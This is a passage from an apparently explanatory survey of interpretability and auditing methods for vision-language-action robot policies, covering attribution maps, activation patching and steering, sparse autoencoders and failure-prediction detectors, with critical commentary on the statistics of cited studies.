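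Makowski and colleagues report "no apparent correlation" between sensitivity and success. With only four models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that none exists. They also warn that ISS scores are not directly comparable between models that predict different numbers of steps, such as AwareVLN and CorrectNav. In a fairer comparison, AwareVLN was less sensitive to the blur overall than NaVILA, but both models kept just over a quarter of their original success rate. A low sensitivity score therefore can't replace running the whole task with the damaged input.

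### Whether maps predict success on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues did find a link between attribution and success, in manipulation. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. The simulator labelled each part of the image as the robot arm, something the task involves, or "nuisance", such as the background. From this they computed the nuisance mass ratio for each image,

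NMR = |H ∩ Ω| / |H|

where H is the set of points with the highest ISS and Ω is the nuisance region. A value of 0.3 means that 30% of the most influential points are on things that should not matter.

Across the 41 tasks, the correlation between NMR and success was −0.77, so tasks where nuisance regions had more influence tended to have lower success rates. The team tried five choices for how many points to include in H, and this was the strongest result. The plot has 205 points because the team ran each task with five random seeds, but runs of the same task give similar results. Treating the 41 tasks, rather than the 205 runs, as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.61 to −0.87.

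The correlation is strong, but it is less clear that NMR predicts generalisation. The correlation pools practised tasks, with an average success rate of 59%, and new ones, with an average of 24%, so part of it could reflect the difference between the two groups. Object size could also contribute, since a small object is harder to grasp and leaves more of the image as background. Correlations within the new tasks alone, adjusted for the area of the nuisance region, would be better evidence.

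The navigation study doesn't contradict this result. Zhang and colleagues compared tasks for one policy and measured which parts of the image it was sensitive to, whereas the memory test compared four policies and measured how much their actions changed. The navigation study's closest measure to NMR is precision. The two models with the highest ISS precision also had the highest success rates without blur, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

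An auditor could use NMR to choose which tasks to test more thoroughly. Tasks with low values should still be tested, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such scores as guarantees. On a real robot, image-labelling software would also have to identify the nuisance regions, and its errors would affect the NMR.

### Maps that follow the instruction's stages

A navigation instruction has several stages, and the relevant object may no longer be in view. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television. When the robot stops, the best view of the television may be in an earlier image, while other stored images show the pool table.

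Their method gives each pair of instruction word i and image patch j the score

M(i, j) = Σ α · max(0, A(i, j) · ∂F/∂A(i, j))

where A is the attention weight, F is the model's raw score for the chosen action, and α gives more weight to the parts of the network with larger gradients. Multiplying by the gradient addresses the weakness of plain attention, because a weight counts only if increasing it would favour the action. The method then estimates which part of the instruction each image relates to. It uses earlier images from a similar stage to adjust the map of the current view, and a filter removes isolated spots.

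A tester can check whether a map identifies the inputs a model uses by removing those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, this should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it little. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) adapted this erasure test to navigation. Yao and colleagues mask the highlighted regions, measure the drop in the log-probability of the chosen action, and subtract the average drop from random masks. In tests of NaVILA on R2R-CE, their maps scored 32.0, compared with 17.7 for the older gradient method Grad-CAM and 14.9 for token activation maps. On RxR-CE, their lead over Grad-CAM was much smaller, at 28.5 to 27.8. The comparison did not include ISS.

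The stage adjustment accounts for little of the improvement. The method already scored 26.6 on R2R-CE without the adjustment or the filter. The adjustment alone raised the score to 27.8, the filter alone to 30.8, and the two together to 32.0.

Yao and colleagues also report that their maps change more from stage to stage than token activation maps do, with an average similarity between stages of 57% compared with 97%. But random maps would also change, and nearly constant maps could be accurate for a policy that keeps using the same cue.

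The maps suggested causes for three failures. In one, the robot had to pass a stove on its way into a dining room but turned towards the stove. The map gave "stove" a high score and "passing by" a low one. An auditor could test this lead by rewording the phrase and repeating the run.

### Whether people should decide what is relevant

Comparing a map with regions marked by people tests both whether the map is accurate and whether the policy uses the right cues. If a robot steers by the fire extinguisher but people marked the sign, an accurate map will highlight the extinguisher and score worse than an inaccurate map that highlights the sign. ISS had higher top-1% precision than integrated gradients on all four navigation models, but this doesn't prove that its maps are more accurate.

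Li and colleagues also distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. They measured plausibility because masking an image can make a captioning model write a different sentence, leaving no fixed word whose probability they could compare. This is less of a problem for a robot with a short list of possible actions, since the tester can fix one action and measure its probability before and after masking, as Yao and colleagues do. Yao and colleagues also measure a map's agreement with the instruction, using scene labels weighted by a language model's estimate of their relevance to the whole instruction. As a result, a map can get credit for highlighting the pool table long after the robot has passed it.

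Human judgement is still necessary, because no measurement of the policy can establish what the task requires. It is better to ask annotators whether changing something in a region would change the correct action than to ask them where they would look. A person finds the supply room by its sign and hardly notices the floor, but a robot needs the floor to avoid a step. Zhang and colleagues count the robot's arm and the table as relevant for a similar reason. Two people should answer independently, since a low score means little if they disagree about the regions.

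An auditor can then handle the two questions separately, using an erasure test on the actual robot policy to check the map and the annotators' answers to identify suspicious highlighted regions. If the extinguisher is one of them, the auditor can move it down the corridor and see whether the robot follows it. A later section covers experiments that check whether attribution methods respond to the model at all.

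### A steering trial without a matched retry

Makowski and colleagues also tried to improve a navigator by changing its activations. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. In simulation, it did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera but only 3% with a low-mounted fisheye camera like the one on the team's robot. To restore the behaviour, they averaged the activations from decisions with reasoning, subtracted the average from decisions without it, and added a multiple of the difference during a run:

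h̃ = h + αd

where h is the original list of activations, d is the difference and α sets the strength. With α = 2, the model reasoned in 90% of decisions. Adding a random list of numbers instead never raised the rate above 3%, so the direction of the change mattered.

On the physical robot, the reported success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. The unmodified policy always went first, and the team turned on steering (α = 3) only after an operator judged that the policy had failed. The percentages match 43 trials, with 16 successes on the first try and 16 more when the 27 failures were retried with steering. The improvement therefore includes the benefit of a second try. Makowski and colleagues report no second try without steering, and they used their random control only in simulation, to measure how often the model reasons.

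If a second try without steering had succeeded as often as the first, it would have recovered about 10 of the 27 failures and raised the overall success rate to about 60%. The true rate without steering could be lower, because the failures probably included the harder routes, or higher, if some failures were bad luck. The observed recovery rate was 59% (95% interval 41% to 75%), so steering may well have helped, but the trial can't show by how much.

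In a smaller experiment, the team changed how DualVLN used concepts from its original language model. They found units associated with words such as "forward" and "left" and fixed their activations at chosen values. Setting them to favour "forward" over turning reduced left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. This suggests that the units can influence movement, but the experiment covered only five episodes.

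A fairer test of the reasoning change would randomly assign each failed run to steering, a random change of the same size, or a retry with no change. The operator who declares the failure and judges the recovery should not know which one the robot receives.

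## Interventions on internal activations

The steering trial on AwareVLN changed a navigator's activations to improve its behaviour. An auditor can make similar changes to find which part of the computation a behaviour depends on.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer VLAs. They worked on the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The output of a block is

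FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the result. Since wᵢ has the same form as the network's final activations, the team could look up which vocabulary words it favours. They picked neurons that favour words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a constant value while OpenVLA ran.

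Holding the "fast" neurons at high activation moved the simulated gripper 27.7% further on average than doing the same with the "slow" neurons. The size of the effect varied a lot with the settings, and a gripper that moves further does not necessarily finish its task sooner. Changing the "up" neurons only in late layers moved the gripper about twelve times as far as changing them only in early layers.

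### What a change to the activations can establish

Suppose the supply-room robot turns left at a junction when its instruction names the supply room, and right when it names the laundry. A tester saves the activations from the supply-room run, starts the laundry run, and overwrites the activations of one layer with the saved ones. This is activation patching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, define its effect at layer ℓ as

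AcP(ℓ) = M(a ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

where M measures the output, for example the error in the predicted movement. Here a_clean stands for the saved activations and a_corrupt for those of the run with the altered instruction. If the robot now turns left, the saved activations were sufficient to change the turn, at least at that junction. Copying the other way, from the laundry run into the supply-room run, tests whether the original activations were necessary.

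How much a patching experiment explains depends on the layer patched. A network computes each movement from its last activations, so patching those will transfer almost any behaviour. Copying the motor command itself, for example, would transfer a turn perfectly without explaining why the robot turned.

Exact patching takes one extra run of the network for each location. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers and produces 50 actions at a time, so testing every layer and position separately would take 900 runs for a single decision. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

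AP(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂M/∂a_corrupt

The last term is the gradient of M in the altered run. The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between the two sets of activations, so it can miss a decisive activation, just as a single gradient can miss a decisive doorway.

A knockout removes a connection instead of replacing its contents. In the version by Shi and colleagues, the attention step becomes

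softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q and K determine how much each token draws on the others, V holds the information passed along, and d is the length of the lists in Q and K. M is a table with 0 for every connection the tester keeps and −∞ for every one the tester blocks, which reduces the blocked connection's weight to zero. If the policy then fails the task, it needed that connection under the conditions of the test, unless the block caused general damage. To check for such damage, the tester should block a connection of similar size elsewhere and see whether the policy still succeeds. If the policy succeeds with the original connection blocked, the information may have travelled by another route.

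Centred kernel alignment (CKA) changes nothing and only measures similarity:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the similarities between inputs follow the same pattern in both tables, and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Shi and colleagues used it to compare models before and after robot training. The largest changes were in the activations for text in π0.5 and for images in OpenVLA. This shows where training altered the network, but not whether the network lost any knowledge or the change affected behaviour.

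### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extended patching from a single decision to a whole rollout. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. Then they ran the policy with the scene and instruction for task B, overwriting its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions.

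To decide which task the arm was following, they compared the direction of each action with the recorded action from task A and the normal action from task B:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A positive Δ means the action was closer to the old task. The main rate leaves out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The table also gives the rate with near-ties included. For GR00T N1.5, this second rate is available only for the velocity of the robot's hand.

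| Model | Followed the old path, near-ties left out | Near-ties counted | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The result for π0.5 covers 1,968 episodes, and general damage does not explain it. When Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size, the actions were closer to the old task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, which is about chance. The policy also failed most of these tasks, so a drop in success alone is weak evidence of what the injected activations contained.

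The effect is smaller on another measure. The team compared the hand's whole path with the two normal paths in 338 episodes, and it was closer to the old one in 87% of them. On the long tasks, it was closer to the old one in only 11 of 24.

The choice of measure matters even more for the other models. X-VLA has the highest rate in the table, but 60% of its steps were near-ties. GR00T's 57.0% is barely above chance, and measured by hand velocity, it rarely followed the old path. It never completed the requested task either, so the injection mostly broke the policy.

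Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its design, in which layers that read from the vision-language model alternate with layers that process the actions. Two features of the experiment could also explain the lower rate. First, the 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language model, and only the expert figure is comparable with π0.5. Second, the software replaced only part of each SmolVLA layer's output but the full output in the other models, and a partial replacement would have a weaker effect in any design.

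An auditor should also check that the software changes something the policy uses. In ACT, a small policy without language input, the injection did not change a single bit of any action, so the recorded override rate of 0% is not evidence of how ACT works.

The team repeated the experiment on a physical arm, using a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They recorded activations while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl and while it stacked a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking activations, the arm carried out the stacking movement in all 26 runs in which the instruction asked for the toy task. When they injected the toy activations and the instruction asked for stacking, the arm carried out the toy movement in 18 of 26 runs. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 runs without injection, and in 1 of 48 runs with random numbers injected.

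The team then moved the object used in the recorded task 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 injected runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there. With the unmodified policy, the arm went to the object's new position.

### Whether the replay explains natural failures

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies fail when someone moves an object because they run movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. LIBERO-PRO's results with moved objects fit that explanation, but the 99.6% result from the injection is weaker evidence than it seems.

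The team overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two in the action expert of π0.5, with activations recorded from an earlier run. By that stage, even a policy that had located the object by sight would have converted its position into a movement. Replaying those activations would therefore send the arm to the old place whether the policy had seen the object or memorised where it stood. Replay does not guarantee the same movement, because π0.5 also starts each prediction from random numbers, which the team copied from the recording only on the physical arm. Still, the experiment mainly shows that late activations contain a movement and no longer a goal that the arm could pursue in a new scene.

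On the physical arm, the unmodified policy followed the object to its new position, which is direct evidence that its natural behaviour is not just a memorised movement. But the object moved only 10 to 15 cm, and the policy may be able to handle a shift that small by sight yet return to the memorised movement when the shift is larger.

A study by Huang and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues cite, offers a rival explanation. It found a similar collapse in a physical robot and attributed it to changes in the image encoder during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes read the relevant information from the activations with over 99% accuracy, so the fault must come later. But the probes they describe identify the type of instruction, so their accuracy does not show that the activations encode where a moved object is.

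Patching could test the explanation on failures that occur without any injection. A tester would:

1. Move an object until the unmodified policy fails, and save its activations.
2. Save the activations from runs where the policy reaches the same new position, perhaps after extra training examples there.
3. Patch the successful activations into the failing run, one layer at a time, starting with the image encoder.

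If correct activations from the image encoder restore the reach, the policy had failed to locate the object. If only changes in the action expert help, the policy had located the object but produced the wrong movement. Extra training changes the weights, so the tester would need to confirm that activations from the retrained policy still work in the original one. It is simpler to find a position where the policy succeeds in some runs and fails in others, and patch activations between those runs.

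### Erasing the object from the image

Masking the object in the camera images also tests whether a policy uses a remembered position, without editing its activations. In every camera view, Shi and colleagues painted the background colour over the object the robot had to pick up. In LIBERO's Object suite, success fell from 95.6% to 13.0% for π0.5, from 99.8% to 57.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 98.6% to 94.2% for X-VLA.

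X-VLA could thus usually pick up an object that the team had painted out. This is good evidence that it relies on remembered positions in this suite, although the painted patch may have left a faint outline. π0.5 mostly failed when it could not see the object. It also showed the clearest replay effect, but its heavy dependence on seeing the target makes it unlikely that it simply runs a stored movement.

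The colour used to cover an object can greatly change the test result. Across all four suites, covering the gripper in the background colour lowered π0.5's score by about 53 points, while covering it in black lowered the score by 7. A black shape still shows where the gripper is. An auditor should therefore try more than one fill colour before concluding whether a policy needs a region.

The masking tests also show that attention weights reveal little about what a model relies on. Shi and colleagues measured how much the 10% of image patches with the most attention overlapped with the task's objects. The overlap (IoU) was 0.15 for OpenVLA and 0.14 for π0.5, which suggests that the two models rely on the objects about equally. But painting over the target lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the whole robot hurt OpenVLA more, reducing its success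 rate to almost zero in every suite even though the target was still visible.

### Where the instruction enters

On LIBERO's Goal suite, the policy π0.5 evidently needs the instruction, but not while it is generating its actions. Grant and colleagues measured a success rate of 5.8% with an empty instruction, compared with 92.6% with the correct one. When Shi and colleagues blocked all text during action generation, the policy still succeeded in 96.5% of runs.

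The explanation lies in prefill, when the vision-language model combines the instruction with the camera images before the action expert generates the movement. Shi and colleagues separately blocked connections during prefill and during generation, using 200 episodes per suite.

| Policy and blocked connection | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
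| π0.5, between image and text in prefill | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| π0.5, to text during generation | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, to images during generation | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, between image and text in prefill, and to text during generation | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA, none | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA, to images in prefill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
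| OpenVLA, to text during generation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, to images during generation | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Blocking information flow between image and text during prefill reduced success in the Goal suite to 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from a policy that ignores its instruction. So the instruction has already altered the image activations before the action expert runs. The expert can then get the goal from the image tokens, and blocking the text tokens no longer matters.

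Patching supports this account. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then replaced the activations at the instruction's positions in one layer of the vision-language model with averages from runs with the real instruction. Success rose to 137 of 150, about the same as with the real instruction (139). Adding a single fixed vector at layer 2 produced 113 successes, while a random vector of the same size produced 6 and the vector for a different task produced 2.

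The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but had failed at layers 9 and 13 in an earlier pilot. This suggests that the vision-language model uses the instruction in its early layers, and that changes to the text in later layers come too late to affect the task. Together, the two studies provide evidence that the early activations are both necessary and sufficient for choosing the task. The patching test did not include a competing instruction, so it does not show whether the same edit could override one.

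The knockout table has some odd results that an auditor would want to explain. In the Long suite, for example, blocking the exchange between image and text during prefill reduced π0.5's score to 0%, but also blocking the text during generation brought it back to 71.5%. Removing the text may help because text processed without the image misleads the action expert. The 0% could also be an error, which an auditor would first check by rerunning the test with new seeds.

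The 39.0% for the Long suite is also a misleading measure of how much the model relies on language. The blocked text included two formatting tokens, which mark the start of the text and a new line. Blocking only those two reduced success from 93.5% to 57.5%, while blocking only the instruction's words reduced it to 86.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from tokens that carry no meaning, probably because the network had learned to use them for something else.

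OpenVLA's zeros have a similar problem. Its instruction sits inside a fixed question about what the robot should do, and the test blocked the whole question. Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA relies on both vision and language, but the model may instead depend on the familiar wording of the question. Settling this would require blocking only the instruction's words.

### Knowing the instruction and following it

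Empty instructions affect other policies to very different degrees, even on the same tasks. Grant and colleagues found that, with empty instructions, success rates in the Object suite were 96% for OpenVLA-OFT, 70% for GR00T N1.5, 60% for X-VLA, 31.6% for π0.5 and 0% for SmolVLA. In the Goal suite, where the scene does not reveal the task, none of the four policies tested scored above 12%.

SmolVLA's 0% success rate with an empty instruction does not show that it follows instructions best. An empty instruction is unlike anything in its training, so the policy may fail because the input is unfamiliar. The 500 runs also provide less information than their number suggests, because each task was repeated 50 times from one fixed starting arrangement. The tests by Fang and colleagues, which give the policy an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, are a better measure of instruction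 following.

Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of π0.5's instructions. The policy did the forbidden task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal wording. LIBERO's training instructions are all positive commands, so they didn't teach the policy what "not" means. A person in a kitchen might well say "don't pick up the knife", and the result suggests that the arm would pick it up.

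Meanwhile, linear probes on late activations identified, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction the policy had received. The network clearly holds this information but barely uses it. The accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding, because the types included an empty instruction, a negated one and one with a different object, and some of these differ in length or by a single word. A probe could separate them without the network representing what the instruction means. The controls described earlier would show how much of the accuracy comes from such differences.

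Shi and colleagues changed the named object in seven of the long tasks and compared success rates before and after. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" lowered the success rate from 75% to 30%, and asking for a mug in place of a book lowered it from 90% to 30%. Other edits, such as milk for butter (100% to 90%), made little difference, and one raised the success rate from 75% to 100%.

If the scores count completions of the original task, as they appear to, a high score after the edit means that the new word had little effect on what the arm did. A low score is harder to interpret, because the arm may have carried out the new instruction or failed at both tasks. Each task seems to have had 20 trials, so small differences could be due to chance. A clearer test would record which object the gripper touched, as Fang and colleagues did.

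Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under a knockout with failures in unfamiliar conditions. A deployed robot will encounter dim light and misplaced cups, but its image and text tokens will stay connected. A knockout can identify a connection that the policy depends on, and the auditor can then look for ordinary disturbances that might weaken it. Losses in the study's knockout and masking tests are also not directly comparable, because π0.5's baseline score on the Long suite was 93.5% in the knockout tests but 75% in the masking tests.

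### Reversed directions in recorded data

Wulff and Cangelosi asked which kinds of words affect the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations (the Long suite) and altered only the instructions. They replaced words with synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions ("left" for "right") or names of objects not in the scene, or left the instruction empty. For each layer of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they estimated how much the altered activations changed the error in the predicted movement.

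Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models, as estimated by attribution patching. Naming an absent object made surprisingly little difference. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the action expert is largely insensitive to whether the named object is present.

The team then ran exact patching on some of the layers to check these estimates. In GR00T, the correlation between the estimates and the exact results was 0.946. In π0.5, it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. At four of π0.5's layers, the estimates for reversed directions were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching gave effects of −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign, and their magnitude was too small by a factor of at least 38.

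An auditor who used only attribution patching on π0.5 could therefore overlook a layer that matters. A sensible procedure is to run exact patching on a random sample of layers, including some that attribution patching ranks low, and to rely on attribution patching only if the two methods agree on that model. Checking only the top-ranked layers would not reveal important layers that it had missed.

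In GR00T, reversing directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the output, but CKA between the normal and altered activations barely changed. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar representations, so a small internal change has a large effect on the action.

Another possible reason is that CKA compares how runs resemble each other within each set of activations. Suppose one activation is +1 whenever the instruction says "left" and −1 whenever it says "right". Swapping the words in every instruction reverses all the signs, but runs that resembled each other before still do. CKA therefore stays at exactly 1, although a robot that used this activation would turn the wrong way every time. Measuring the distance between the two sets of activations would detect the swap. A high CKA score therefore cannot show that an altered instruction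 left the policy's behaviour unchanged.

The directional results also rest on few tasks, because only about four of the ten LIBERO-10 instructions contain a word such as "left" or "bottom". The study is open loop and compares each prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly follows an instruction changed to "right plate" scores as badly as one whose predictions the change merely disrupts. The results therefore show that language influences the predicted movement, but not that the model interprets the words correctly or that a robot would end up at the wrong plate.

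### Sparse autoencoders

Patching moves whole sets of activations, which may represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them into features that people can name. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them, in the form

z = TopK(W(h − b)),  ĥ = Wᵀz + b

where h is the list of activations for one token and b is a constant. W produces four to eight times as many features as h has numbers, and TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W and b so that the reconstruction ĥ is as close as possible to h. To name a feature, the team looked for those that were more active in tasks with a given concept, such as a particular object or motion, than in tasks without it.

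A name found this way reflects a correlation. To test whether the policy uses the feature, a tester switches it off during a run:

h′ = h + Wᵀ(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the list of features with the chosen one set to zero. Switching off a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of concept-task combinations for SmolVLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. The features may still matter, because several of them may carry the same information, so that it remains available when one is switched off.

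Before naming any features, an auditor should check whether the policy still works when the SAE's reconstruction ĥ replaces the original activation h. Grant and colleagues did this for π0.5, whose normal success rate across the four LIBERO suites was 89.9%. The rate fell to 81.3% with an SAE that processed each of the 50 action positions separately. It fell to 3.3% with an SAE that averaged the positions first and wrote the same result back to all of them, even though this SAE preserved over 95% of the variance in its training data.

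A high share of explained variance can accompany total failure because this measure gives the most weight to whatever varies most. The differences between action positions, which determine when the arm approaches and when it grips, may be comparatively small. An SAE trained on averages never receives those differences, so its score cannot reflect their loss.

Compared with keeping positions separate, averaging them lowered OpenVLA-OFT from 80.1% to 7.3%, left SmolVLA at about 67%, and raised X-VLA from 50.6% to 80.4%. The original OpenVLA failed completely with an SAE at any layer but the last. It selects each action from 256 fixed steps, so a small reconstruction error can lead to the wrong step, and these mistakes accumulate. Auditors can't assume that an SAE design that works on one policy will work on another.

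Testers can avoid much of the damage by adding only the intended change, as in the formula for h′, and leaving the rest of h unchanged. This eliminated the averaging collapse in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. But the policy then keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. Switching off a feature named "bowl" may leave other information about the bowl in that remainder, and the arm may go on using it. Failure detectors that only read SAE features don't disturb the robot's movements, though they too can miss a warning sign that the SAE left out.

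## Predicting failures from internal signals

Testers can use a detector that reads only activations to check whether interpretability is useful in practice. The test is whether activations predict failed runs better than the robot's actions, its camera images and the time elapsed, which are all easier to obtain. If elapsed time alone predicts failures just as well, an auditor has no reason to examine the network's activations for this purpose.

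### How a failure detector works

To train a detector, a tester runs the policy many times, saves its activations at every step, and labels each run as a success or a failure. *SAFE* (2025), on which later studies build, uses activations eₜ from the policy's last layer. In one version, the failure score at step t is a running total,

sₜ = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to t

where g is a small network and σ, as in a linear probe, keeps each step's value between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores of failed runs and lowers those of successful ones. A second version uses an LSTM, a small network with a memory, and its score always stays between 0 and 1.

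If each run has only one label, the early steps of a failed run count as failures even if the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore labels each step, and counts a step as a failure once the robot has stopped making meaningful progress. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as the first step at which the score reaches the alarm threshold. The failure time is when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. The warning time is the failure time minus the detection time, so it is negative if the alarm comes after the failure.

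Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs that the detector did not train on. Suppose a tester has 19 such runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The tester sorts the highest scores from each run in ascending order and uses the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 as the threshold. If the top three are 0.61, 0.66 and 0.83, the threshold is 0.66. The highest score from a new successful run is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among the old scores, and only the top two places are above 0.66, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20. A 1% limit would need at least 99 successful runs.

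*SAFE* uses a version whose threshold changes during the run. In either version, the limit holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, and it does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When failures are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. One threshold caught 80% of the failures and flagged 2.0% of the successes, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. A lower threshold caught 96% of the failures but flagged 6.1% of the successes, or about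 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones. Most alarms at that threshold would interrupt a run that was going to succeed.

### Activations compared with the robot's outputs

*SAFE* compares its detectors with signals from the policy's outputs, such as the spread among ten sampled actions or the agreement between one planned movement and the next. The table gives AUROC on tasks not used to train the detectors. The last column shows the best output signal for each row.

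| Policy and simulator | Activations, running total | Activations, LSTM | Best output signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| π0, SIMPLER | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Activations predicted failures clearly better than outputs in two settings and slightly worse in the other two. Choosing the best output signal after seeing the results biases the comparison slightly towards outputs. Using activations also adds less overhead, because sampling ten actions makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while the activation-based detector adds less than 1%.

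The probabilities that a policy assigns to its own output tokens did worst, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.62 on new tasks. This kind of confidence also seems to be a poor guide to success when instructions are reworded. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave OpenVLA four wordings of each instruction, including the one it was trained on. Its success rate was 38 points lower with a paraphrase, but it was most confident with the training wording only 37% of the time, where chance is 25%.

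The simulation results in *SAFE* include no baseline for elapsed time or camera images. Elapsed time matters especially for the running total. If σ(g) were 0.5 at every step, a success that ended after 200 steps would score 100, and a failure that ran to a limit of 520 steps would score 260. The detector would separate them perfectly without having learned anything. The LSTM version does not add up its scores and did nearly as well on average, so elapsed time probably doesn't explain the whole result. However, the maximum score over a longer run also tends to be higher by chance.

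A detector could also take a shortcut by learning which tasks are hard. The physical trials guard against this better because they used 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures, so knowing the task did not help predict the outcome. The running-total detector still ranked first in these trials.

### What the task alone predicts

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of LIBERO's ten long tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 runs succeeded. To predict failure, they trained a simple classifier for each time step on activations averaged over the previous 40 steps, and tested it on 95 other runs. Raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.80, and the 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave 0.81, so splitting the activations into features lost little predictive information. In the first 80 steps, the AUROC was 0.68.

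The only simple baseline in the study predicts the more common outcome at each time step, which is too weak. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy. A predictor that assigned every run its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs, which is as good as the detector in the first 80 steps. The training and test runs came from the same ten tasks, so the detector may largely have learned to recognise the hard tasks.

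This detector also probably uses little of what the policy has computed about its task. Rogers and colleagues took the activations at the image patches in the earliest layer. OpenVLA places the image patches before the instruction, and each token draws only on the tokens before it, so these activations contain no information from the instruction. The detector is therefore close to the camera-image baseline that other studies lack.

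The study's measure of warning time is more useful because an alarm helps only if the robot can still recover. To find when recovery was still possible, the team restored saved simulator states from failed runs and ran the policy four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which no continuation succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC for SAE features was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). This comparison matched failed and successful runs by time, so elapsed time can't explain the result, but differences in task difficulty could.

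| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Even the middle setting would interrupt one in four good runs and miss the chance to prevent nearly half of the failures. The point of no return is also only a rough estimate, because it is based on four continuations. It reflects whether this policy could recover, not whether a person could correct the problem.

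### What a stopwatch predicts

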